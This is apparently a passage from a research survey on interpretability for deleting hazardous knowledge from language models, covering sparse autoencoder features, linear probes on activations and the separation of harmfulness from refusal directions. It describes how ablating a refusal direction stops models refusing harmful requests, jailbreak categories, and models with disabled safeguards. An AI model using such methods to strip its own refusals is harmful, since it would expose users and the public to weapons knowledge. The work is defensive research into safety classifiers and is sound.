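Suppose that 200 tokens in a large sample are about biological weapons, and that a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, including 150 of those 200. Its specificity is 150/1,000, or 15%, and its sensitivity is 150/200, or 75%. (Statisticians call the first measure precision and use "specificity" for something else.) An engineer who clamped the feature wherever it was active would disturb 850 unrelated tokens and miss 50 relevant ones.

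Templeton and colleagues measured the specificity of four features in detail, none of them about weapons: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for a clean match with the label. Strong activations matched the label well, but weak ones often didn't. For example, the transit feature was weakly active on assembly instructions about which holes to use for which parts.

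Aizi (2024) points out in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that most activations are weak. From the ratings in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, he concludes that the median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. He estimates by eye that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. If the weapons features are similar, most of the text that activates them has nothing to do with weapons.

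How much this matters is debatable. Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations influence the model's behaviour most. One of Aizi's co-authors agrees in a comment on his post, saying that removing weak activations damages the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The co-author suggests weighting activations by their strength when measuring how well a label fits.

This is a good defence when the edit is ablation, because setting a weak activation to zero changes little, but it works poorly for the clamping method of Farrell and colleagues, which sets activations to a fixed negative value. If the value is $-20$, an activation of 10 changes by 30 and an activation of 1 changes by 21. The weaker activation is a tenth as strong but changes by 70% as much, so clamping would disturb text unrelated to the topic almost as much as text about it.

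Templeton and colleagues found that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can make a feature more specific without much loss in reconstruction. But a higher threshold also makes the feature miss more of the relevant text. Aizi describes the same problem for an alarm based on the code-error feature, where a low threshold gives too many false alarms and a high one misses some errors.

### Sensitivity, splitting and absorption

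Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of texts about the topic. Templeton and colleagues checked it only with Wikipedia sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a larger test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, asked a language model to write 10 more like them, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature.

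Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for real examples. So the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the texts.

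About 94% of these features scored above half, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded about 80% of the features they sampled because those features either activated too rarely or stopped responding when the examples were shortened. A feature for a rare hazardous topic could easily be among those excluded. The test also compares a feature only with its own examples, so a feature that responded to every news report about biological weapons and to no laboratory report could get a perfect score.

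In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) started from the concept instead and had Claude rate how relevant existing texts were to it. According to a summary that Claude wrote, individual features often failed to activate even on highly relevant text, which suggests that several features together represent a broad topic.

One reason is feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one, each for a narrower concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had described this in a much smaller model. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary became two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one.

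The feature for biological weapons may have split in the same way. The published list has one feature on the subject from the 1M dictionary and eight from the 34M one, if we count those for dangerous viruses. The eight include separate features for terrorist use, for accidental release or misuse, and for smallpox, as well as two with nearly identical labels about modifying viruses to make them more dangerous. We can't tell from the labels alone whether all eight came from the one feature.

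Larger dictionaries are more likely to have a feature for a rare concept, but Tian and colleagues found across seven types of SAE that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow.

Another cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for mathematics that stays inactive on text about algebra because a feature for algebra is active instead. The penalty on active features rewards this arrangement. Suppose that a model represents virology and weapons by directions $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other, and that a text on biological weapons contains one unit of each. With a separate feature for each direction, the penalty is

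$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$$

A single feature with direction $\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{w}$ gives the same reconstruction at a lower cost:

$$\lambda\lVert \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{w} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

So training can favour a "biological weapons" feature that includes virology, with the ordinary virology feature switched off on texts about weapons.

In this example, the combined feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the virology direction, even though the virology and weapons directions are at right angles in the model. A cosine between two dictionary features can therefore overstate how much the underlying concepts overlap in the model. Projecting the combined direction out of every activation would halve the virology readout on ordinary virology texts. Clamping the feature only where it is active would not change the readout on those texts if the feature is inactive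 on them.

Templeton and colleagues describe the neighbourhoods of three Claude 3 Sonnet features in detail, for the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology and inner conflict, and find that features with similar directions tend to have related meanings. The immunology feature is near clusters of features for particular diseases, parts of the immune system, and techniques such as vaccines. The biological-weapons features are probably also close to some ordinary virology features, but the published results don't include a cosine similarity between a weapons feature and a benign one.

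### Do the same features reappear?

Aizi also doubts that dictionaries reliably contain the features that someone might want. As a check, he took all 22 features from the 1M dictionary in the paper's appendix and looked for a related label among the listed features from the 34M dictionary. He found one for only seven of them. These are his results for the features that involve weapons or terrorism:

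| Feature in the 1M dictionary | Counterpart that Aizi found in the 34M dictionary |
|---|---|
| Discussion of biological weapons or warfare | Biological weapons, viruses and bioweapons |
| Enrichment and other steps in building a nuclear weapon | None |
| Descriptions of making weapons or drugs | How to make drugs |
| People planning terrorist attacks | Bomb-making, improvised weapons and terrorist tactics |
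| Concern about terrorism or other malicious attacks | Terrorists or states acquiring weapons of mass destruction |

Fewer than a third of the features reappeared in a dictionary 32 times as large, so Aizi concludes that the method doesn't find a consistent set of features. Whether it finds an important feature may depend on the random starting point of the training run.

The count depends on how loosely one matches the labels. The label of his counterpart for "making weapons or drugs" doesn't mention weapons. But he lists no counterpart for phishing and spoofing attacks, although the 34M list includes a feature for scam and spam emails. Another reader could easily count five or ten.

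Another commenter raised the more serious objection that the published lists aren't exhaustive. The commenter is 80% confident that a search of the full 34M dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the missing features. Aizi accepts that the lists may be incomplete, but thinks some of the pairs match too neatly to have come from random checks.

The search method could explain the neat pairs. If the researchers used the same prompts on both dictionaries, they would have found matching features, and the lists would still leave out anything they hadn't searched for. The frequency rule also counts against Aizi's reading. A concept common enough to have a feature in the 1M dictionary should be well above the threshold for the 34M one, though it might be split among several narrower features there. Features for nuclear enrichment are therefore more likely to be missing from the list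 than from the dictionary. The tally is weak evidence that dictionaries are inconsistent, but it shows that the published list is not a complete inventory of the model's weapons-related features.

Training the dictionary on more text about the topic could make the relevant features easier to find. Aizi's co-author reports that an SAE trained only on chess data had only chess features, and recommends including many texts on the subject of interest. The full version of Anthropic's *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes dictionaries trained with extra biology text to get better biology features, and classifiers that use dictionary features to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. In the short announcement of the same work, Anthropic asks readers to treat it as preliminary.

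## Telling hazardous from benign science by a linear classifier on activations

To train a linear probe, a researcher labels some texts as hazardous and others as benign, and training finds a direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups. The researcher can therefore choose the concept, whereas a feature dictionary may have no feature for it. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, and Google and Anthropic have used them to detect dangerous requests. It is less clear whether probes reveal anything about deleting hazardous knowledge, since a model's activations could separate hazardous from benign virology along one direction even if the model stores most of its knowledge of both in the same place.

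### Training and testing a probe

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest design. If text $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, and $\mathbf{x}_{i,j}$ is the activation vector of token $j$ at a chosen layer, the probe's score is

$$s_i = \sigma\left(b + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the learned direction, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise

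$$-\sum_i \left[\ell_i \log s_i + (1-\ell_i)\log(1-s_i)\right]$$

where the label $\ell_i$ is 1 for a hazardous text and 0 for a benign one. The language model itself doesn't change. The probe flags a text if its score is above a threshold, which researchers usually set on a second group of texts before testing the probe on a third.

The classifier needs to be tested on separate texts because it can fit its training texts even when their labels are random. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, such as the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling of 2,305 texts.

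At a given threshold, a probe's recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of hazardous texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign texts it flags. Suppose a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and 100 out of 100,000 biology questions are hazardous. The probe flags 95 hazardous questions and 999 benign ones, so fewer than 9% of the flagged questions are hazardous. For half of them to be hazardous, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

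AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, can easily be above 0.99 for such a probe. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, therefore prefer a version that covers only false-positive rates $f$ between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} \text{recall}(f)\,\frac{df}{f}$$

This "log-space AUROC" is the average recall over that range. Guessing gives about 2%, rather than the 50% of ordinary AUROC.

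### The choice of benign examples

A linear classifier will use any difference between the two groups of texts it is trained on. If the hazardous texts are about virology and the benign texts are about history, a direction for biology separates them almost perfectly, and the result doesn't measure hazard. Comparing restricted virology with textbook virology prevents the classifier from relying on subject, so it is the comparison that matters for deletion.

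Some shortcuts have nothing to do with a prompt's subject. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found one while preparing their 2025 post *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. One of the best features for separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to be a feature for question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so every question was in the harmless set.

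A false-positive rate can also be low because the test data is easy. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports an average false-positive rate below 1.5% across seven benchmarks of benign prompts, with no false positives on code and school mathematics. The benchmarks are mostly general instructions, reasoning problems and exam questions, few of which look like requests for dangerous science.

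He and colleagues' results are clearer because they tested one chemistry probe against several benign sets. They trained it on the MLP activations of every layer, separately for three open models. The harmful examples were the same 895 each time, from exercises in which people tried to get a model to answer questions about chemical weapons. The table shows log-space AUROC in percent.

| Benign comparison set | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
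|---|---|---|---|
| School and college science questions (MMLU) | 99.87 | 99.94 | 97.90 |
| Chemistry texts (ChemPile) | 94.45 | 90.51 | 87.67 |
| Random user chats outside chemistry | 87.63 | 86.84 | 89.14 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 81.19 | 72.29 | 74.42 |
| Chemistry reasoning problems (Ether0) | 78.30 | 67.33 | 71.61 |
| Real users' harmless chemistry questions | 68.00 | 69.92 | 76.82 |

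When the benign examples are real users' chemistry questions, the Llama probe misses about a third of the harmful examples, on average over the range. Testing it only on MMLU would make the problem look solved. Subject matter can't fully explain the difference, since random chats about other subjects were harder to separate from the harmful examples than MMLU science was. Format probably matters too, because random chats, unlike exam questions, look like requests to a chatbot.

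The biology results show a similar gap. The probe on Llama scored 96.00% when the benign set was random harmless chats, but 68.29% on Bio-Conv, a private collection of harmful and harmless biology conversations. The scores fell from 94.07% to 66.88% on Qwen and from 95.24% to 73.99% on Gemma. The harmful examples also differed between the two tests, so the change in benign examples may not explain the whole drop.

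### Keywords, meaning and the design of the probe

He and colleagues suspected that single alarming words cause many of the false alarms. They took 64 sensitive biology terms and had a language model write 448 plainly innocent prompts with them, such as crossword clues and requests to reword an email. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary tests, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Most of the probes also flagged requests for advice on a computer game about spreading a disease.

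But the probes must depend on how the model interprets a text, and not just on its characters. They were close to guessing on text in simple ciphers. After He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to read the ciphers, the same probes had AUROCs of about 96% to 99% without retraining. A Llama probe trained only on English also had an AUROC of 99.66% on other languages, compared with 99.88% on English. That test used random chats as its benign set, though, so it may show only that the model recognises biology in many languages.

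Results also depend on how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. Many designs give most of the weight to the highest-scoring stretch of text, so one alarming term can decide the outcome. He et al. average the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and penalise isolated spikes in benign text during training. Their probe scored 68.29% at telling harmful from harmless biology on Bio-Conv with Llama, while the best of the older designs scored 53.53% and another scored 19.58%. A poor probe result is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of knowledge share directions, because a better design may still separate them.

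For chemistry, probes on the residual stream scored 6.6 to 12 points lower than probes on the MLP outputs. Most work on directions and dictionaries uses the residual stream, so it may miss distinctions that are easier to find elsewhere in the model.

### Probes at Google and Anthropic

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests to carry out cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested the probes on ordinary coding prompts and on "hard negatives", which are legitimate security requests that resemble attacks, such as asking how a famous data breach happened or asking for a review of code for weaknesses. Security experts selected and labelled the hard negatives. The study's findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed.

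| Classifier | False positives, coding prompts | False positives, hard negatives | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% |
| Probe design chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% |

The simple probe raised about eleven times as many false alarms on security questions as on coding prompts. If 100 out of 100,000 security questions were attacks, the probe would flag about 86 of the attacks and 11,400 legitimate questions.

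Part of this may come from how Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds. Their data for this contained everyday prompts and attacks but no hard negatives, so nothing in the procedure directly limited false alarms on security questions. They also consider occasional false alarms on such questions acceptable, and their overall error score counts false alarms on everyday prompts 25 times as heavily as these. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the whole request, raised more false alarms on hard negatives than either probe (third row of the table), so some of the errors may come from requests that are ambiguous or hard to label rather than from overlap between directions.

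*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a linear probe trained on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a chatbot, the probe missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 attacks. It flagged benign scientific requests more often than a separate fine-tuned classifier did, so a low refusal rate on everyday chats does not guarantee a low rate on scientific ones.

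Anthropic tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the first stage of a larger system. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The whole system would have refused 0.05% of exchanges, so about 99% of those escalated would have been let through. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check.

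No published study appears to test a probe on matched passages from one discipline, such as a restricted virology text and a textbook passage of the same length, style and vocabulary. Bio-Conv comes closest, but its conversations are not matched one to one. He et al. trained their chemistry probe on something like matched pairs, but the benign test sets came from other sources. For each combination of rule, persona and situation in the training data, a language model wrote one harmful question and one harmless question on a related topic.

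### Sparse autoencoder features as probes

A probe can also use SAE feature values instead of raw activations. Smith and colleagues compared the two approaches on prompts with harmful intent, at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe on a few meaningful features to pick up fewer accidental patterns and therefore do better on unfamiliar data.

The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out prompts like those in training and 0.999 on a set with new sources and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Some harmless prompts in the new set contained a harmful request but asked only for synonyms of its key words or for the text in capitals, so the probe evidently detected more than harmful vocabulary.

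A probe on the best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on new ones. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. These scored 0.0018 lower than ordinary probes on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones, so the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information.

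Other comparisons are less one-sided. According to Smith and colleagues, Anthropic's note on biology misuse found a slight advantage for SAE features, because taking each feature's maximum over the prompt helped pick up evidence scattered through it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE probes win on some datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Goodfire, an interpretability company, replies that such tests mostly use clean labels and data close to the training set, which may understate the value of SAEs in practice. This objection applies less to Smith and colleagues, who tested on new sources and new jailbreaks.

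Sam Marks raised a different objection in a comment on the post. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, probes on a few features might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than testing a claim about dictionaries. Smith and colleagues offer several possible explanations for their result, one of which is that the model has no single concept for harmful intent and the linear probe combines many other concepts.

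### From separating to removing

A few lines of arithmetic show how a probe could do this. Suppose that hazardous and benign texts differ by only 0.4 standard deviations along each of $n$ independent directions, with normally distributed values. A probe that combines them all has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.4\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One direction gives 0.61, 20 give 0.90 and 100 give 0.998. The 100 differences might be in tone, length, source and level of detail. The probe would be nearly perfect even if none of those directions carried any hazardous knowledge.

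Deletion has to reach the knowledge itself. Suppose that a model's activations on virology texts have the form

$$\mathbf{h} = t\,\mathbf{u} + \sum_i k_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

where $t$ is 1 for a restricted report and 0 for a textbook, and the $\mathbf{v}_i$ are directions for the biological content, at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$. A probe along $\mathbf{u}$ separates the two kinds of text perfectly. Projecting out $\mathbf{u}$ leaves every $k_i$ as it was, so later layers that use only the content directions work exactly as before, and the model can still answer the restricted question. Removing the $\mathbf{v}_i$ would prevent that, but the textbook answers depend on them too. A classifier needs only one direction that differs between the groups, whereas precise deletion needs the hazardous knowledge itself to lie in what differs.

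Several directions can separate two classes of examples equally well, so a probe's high score doesn't show which one to delete. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), probes trained on 100 examples per class had an AUROC of about 1 regardless of how strongly training penalised large weights. With the strongest penalty, the probe's direction was almost exactly the difference between the average activations of the two classes, but weaker penalties allow other directions. Another comment on the DeepMind post reports that directions from linear probes classified well in earlier experiments but were useless for steering or ablation, while the difference between class averages worked for both.

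Even a direction that correctly separates hazardous from benign text may have little to do with the facts in the text. In the prompt that He and colleagues gave their language-model classifier, a conversation about biology counts as harmless if it has a clear medical, educational or defensive purpose and gives no guidance on attacks. The same fact about a virus could therefore appear in both groups, and a probe that separated them perfectly would be detecting differences in purpose. A model can also recognise a subject without knowing much about it. For example, it might identify a restricted report by its style but be unable to answer any questions about its contents.

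Probes can also miss knowledge that is still in the model, as they seem to have done after RMU. To test whether a direction carries the knowledge, a researcher has to remove that direction and then ask the model both hazardous and benign questions.

A probe can still be useful as a gate that applies an edit only when a text looks hazardous. Dynamic SAE Guardrails uses SAE features as the gate. This approach can work even if hazardous and benign knowledge share every content direction, because the edit has no effect when the gate is off. However, false positives disrupt benign answers. If 100 of 100,000 biology questions are hazardous, a gate with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would block 95 hazardous questions and disrupt the answers to 999 legitimate ones.

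## Harmfulness as a direction separate from subject knowledge

A probe that separates hazardous from benign requests may be detecting the model's estimate of whether a request is harmful. Chat models need such an estimate because developers train them to refuse harmful requests. If a model represents harmfulness separately from its knowledge of a subject, an edit could make it refuse every question about a pathogen without deleting any of its knowledge about that pathogen.

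In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a direction from the difference between each chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later researchers often assumed that the direction represented harmfulness. But chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that represented only refusal would have given the same results.

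### Two positions in the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell harmfulness and refusal apart in the activations of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. A chat template adds a few special tokens after the user's instruction to mark the start of the model's turn. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template. Both positions can access the whole instruction through attention.

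To separate harmfulness from refusal, they used harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At each layer, they computed the average activation for refused harmful instructions and for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the unusual cases were closer to. At the last instruction token, accepted harmful instructions were mostly closer to the harmful average, and refused harmless instructions to the harmless average. At the last template token, instructions instead grouped by whether the model refused them. In Llama 2, this change appeared only in later layers.

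This gave two directions, each a difference of means at its own position:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{refuse}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{accepted}}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation of a group, taken at the last instruction token for $\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}}$ and at the last template token for $\mathbf{v}_{\text{refuse}}$. The average cosine between the two vectors was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

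*HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families. The evidence on refusal is less consistent. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) extracted a refusal direction with the 2024 method and found that wrongly refused harmless prompts overlapped with answered ones along that direction. Zhao and colleagues' result suggests those prompts should instead resemble refused ones, at least at the last template token.

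### A test in which the directions have opposite effects

Both directions can cause refusals. At the best layer, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions made Llama 3 refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

Zhao and colleagues therefore used a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different answers. They asked models whether each instruction could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model inclined to refuse would also answer "No". For harmless instructions, where "No" is correct, adding the harmfulness direction made the models switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting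 the refusal direction did not.

The harmfulness direction leads to a refusal in one setting and to "Certainly" in the other, so it must do more than promote the wording of refusals. We learn less from the test about the refusal direction, because if that direction simply makes "No" more likely, it could hide a change in the model's estimate of harm. The two interventions also differed, since the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect on the instruction tokens alone.

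A bigger problem, common to many probes, is that the two groups of instructions differ in subject as well as in harm. The harmful ones came from collections of dangerous requests, and many of the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general set of everyday instructions. Adding $\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}}$ to a question about switching off the lights might therefore shift its subject towards crime, and "Certainly" would then be a reasonable answer. The refused harmless instructions don't rule this out, because many of them, such as one asking how to "sever" one's employment, use an alarming word but have an innocent subject.

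### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness representation into a classifier called Latent Guard. It computes

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(\mathbf{h}^l, \boldsymbol{\mu}^l_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(\mathbf{h}^l, \boldsymbol{\mu}^l_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{h}^l$ is the activation vector at the last instruction token in layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. A positive score means that the instruction is closer on average to the harmful examples, and Latent Guard then flags it. The two averages come from just 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

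The researchers compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The test focused on cases the chat model had gotten wrong, including three kinds of jailbreak. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Chat model | Classifier | Jailbreak: added suffix | Jailbreak: persuasion | Jailbreak: template | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
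|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

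Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. In many of these cases, the model evidently represented a request as harmful but still answered it.

The results were much worse on text from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, the Qwen2 version detected 34.0% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged about 20% of the safe ones, while Llama Guard 3 detected 47.2% and wrongly flagged about 7%. On the violence category of an OpenAI moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version scored 37.2%, but adding a few examples from that category to the harmful average raised the score to 88.3%. A general representation of harm shouldn't need new examples for each subject, so the gain suggests that the average contained a good deal of information about the subjects and style of its original examples.

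Fine-tuning experiments give better evidence that the harmfulness representation is separate from behaviour. The researchers trained models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness scores of those instructions hardly changed.

### How dangerous subjects lead to refusals

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, gets from the subject of a request to an estimate of harm. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that computes with 30 million mostly interpretable features and estimated how strongly each feature influenced others on a given prompt.

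In one prompt, a user asked how to make a weapon. The weapon's name activated features for that weapon and for weapons in general. Together with the word "make", those features activated others for making the weapon, which then activated features for dangerous weapon requests. These combined with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant to activate features for harmful requests and refusals. The harmful-request and refusal features made the model more likely to output "I", the word that usually begins its refusals.

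Lindsey and colleagues found the same arrangement in connections that don't depend on a particular prompt. Features for specific dangerous concepts, such as backdoors in hacking, fed into features for harmful requests of many kinds. The specific features mostly responded to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while the general features mostly responded to conversations in which a user asks for something harmful. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. The researchers hypothesize that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general harmful-request features.

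If the bioweapons features in Claude 3 Sonnet also feed such general features, suppressing a bioweapons feature might weaken the model's refusals as well as any knowledge that depends on that feature. An engineer trying to remove hazardous knowledge this way could make the model more willing to share whatever remained.

The tracing method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the substitute model doesn't reproduce the original perfectly. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why information moves from one token to another. However, the researchers checked some of the traced steps by changing features in the original model.

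### One harmfulness direction or several

Harm might have a different direction in each area, although the arrangement in Claude suggests one general signal with many specific inputs. Zhao and colleagues extracted separate directions for 11 categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The refusal directions were more alike, with an average of 0.89. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model answer "No" to the harm question for all harmful instructions in that category. Subtracting the adult content direction had the same effect, but subtracting the political campaigning direction produced a "No" for only 32% of them.

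*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found much less variety. In nearly every layer of its main model, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of probe directions for different kinds of harm. If many unit vectors all have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, the best single dimension accounts for a fraction of about $\rho$ of their squared length. A cosine of 0.6 would give only about 60%, so the two results conflict.

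Part of the conflict may come from how researchers estimate directions. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) used two methods, a linear classifier and a difference of means, to estimate the direction separating the same 10 harmful and 10 neutral prompts in Gemma 2 9B. The two estimates had a cosine of only 0.68. With so few examples, many different directions separate the groups perfectly. A cosine of 0.6 between the directions for two categories is therefore weak evidence that the model represents their harm differently, especially if the estimates are noisy.

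*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier to distinguish ten categories of harmful prompts using one activation vector, and its average AUROC was 0.937. This result may reflect differences in subject, since categories such as self-harm and harassment are about different things. A model with one harmfulness direction and ordinary subject directions could produce the same score.

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) controlled for subject more carefully. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 categories, each pair containing a harmful and a harmless prompt closely matched in topic and wording. They computed a direction for each category and a general direction from pairs across all categories, then projected the general direction out of each category's direction. If the general direction contained all the harm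 information, adding the remainder to a harmless request should not make the model call the request harmful.

The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models tested. Those for illegal activity and physical harm, the categories that include weapons, had smaller effects. The remainder for malware had little or no effect, so the estimate of harm for malware seems to lie mostly along the general direction. The categories ranked very similarly across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

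The categories didn't include dangerous science, and even matched pairs can differ in subject. For example, one harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow an illegal crop indoors, and its partner asks for the same plan for tomatoes. Hazardous and benign virology would often be harder to tell apart, since both could involve the same organism and process.

The same experiment shows that directions can be orthogonal at one layer without being independent. The researchers added each remainder at a layer where it was orthogonal to the general harmfulness direction. In later layers, most remainders still moved the activations towards that direction, and by more than random orthogonal directions did. This fits the connections in Claude, where features for a dangerous subject activate features for harmful requests in later layers. Removing the harmfulness direction at one layer might therefore fail,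 because later layers could rebuild it from the subject.

### Whether the facts stay in place

None of these steering experiments measured the models' knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) came closer by giving Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. Llama refused in about 10% of its attempts at the open questions, and Qwen in about 1%. With options, both models almost always chose a letter, and their accuracy was about the same on questions they tended to refuse in open form as on the others. The models therefore had much of the knowledge they withheld by refusing.

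Removing the refusal direction made Llama less likely to refuse the open questions but hardly changed its multiple-choice answers. This is the expected result if refusal and knowledge are separate, but the test is weak. At the layer where the refusal direction was clearest, activations on the multiple-choice questions had a cosine of less than 0.04 with it, so the edit removed less than 0.2% of their squared length. The experiment also removed the refusal direction rather than the harmfulness direction, so it doesn't show how removing the latter would affect the answers. Measuring accuracy on open questions before and after removing the harmfulness direction would be more informative.

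Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for a similar separation in the weights, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. They collected harmful answers from models with disabled safeguards and scored each weight $W_{ij}$ by

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

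where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on harmful answer $x$. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the answer less likely. The researchers took the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, left out those that also mattered for harmless tasks, and set the rest to zero.

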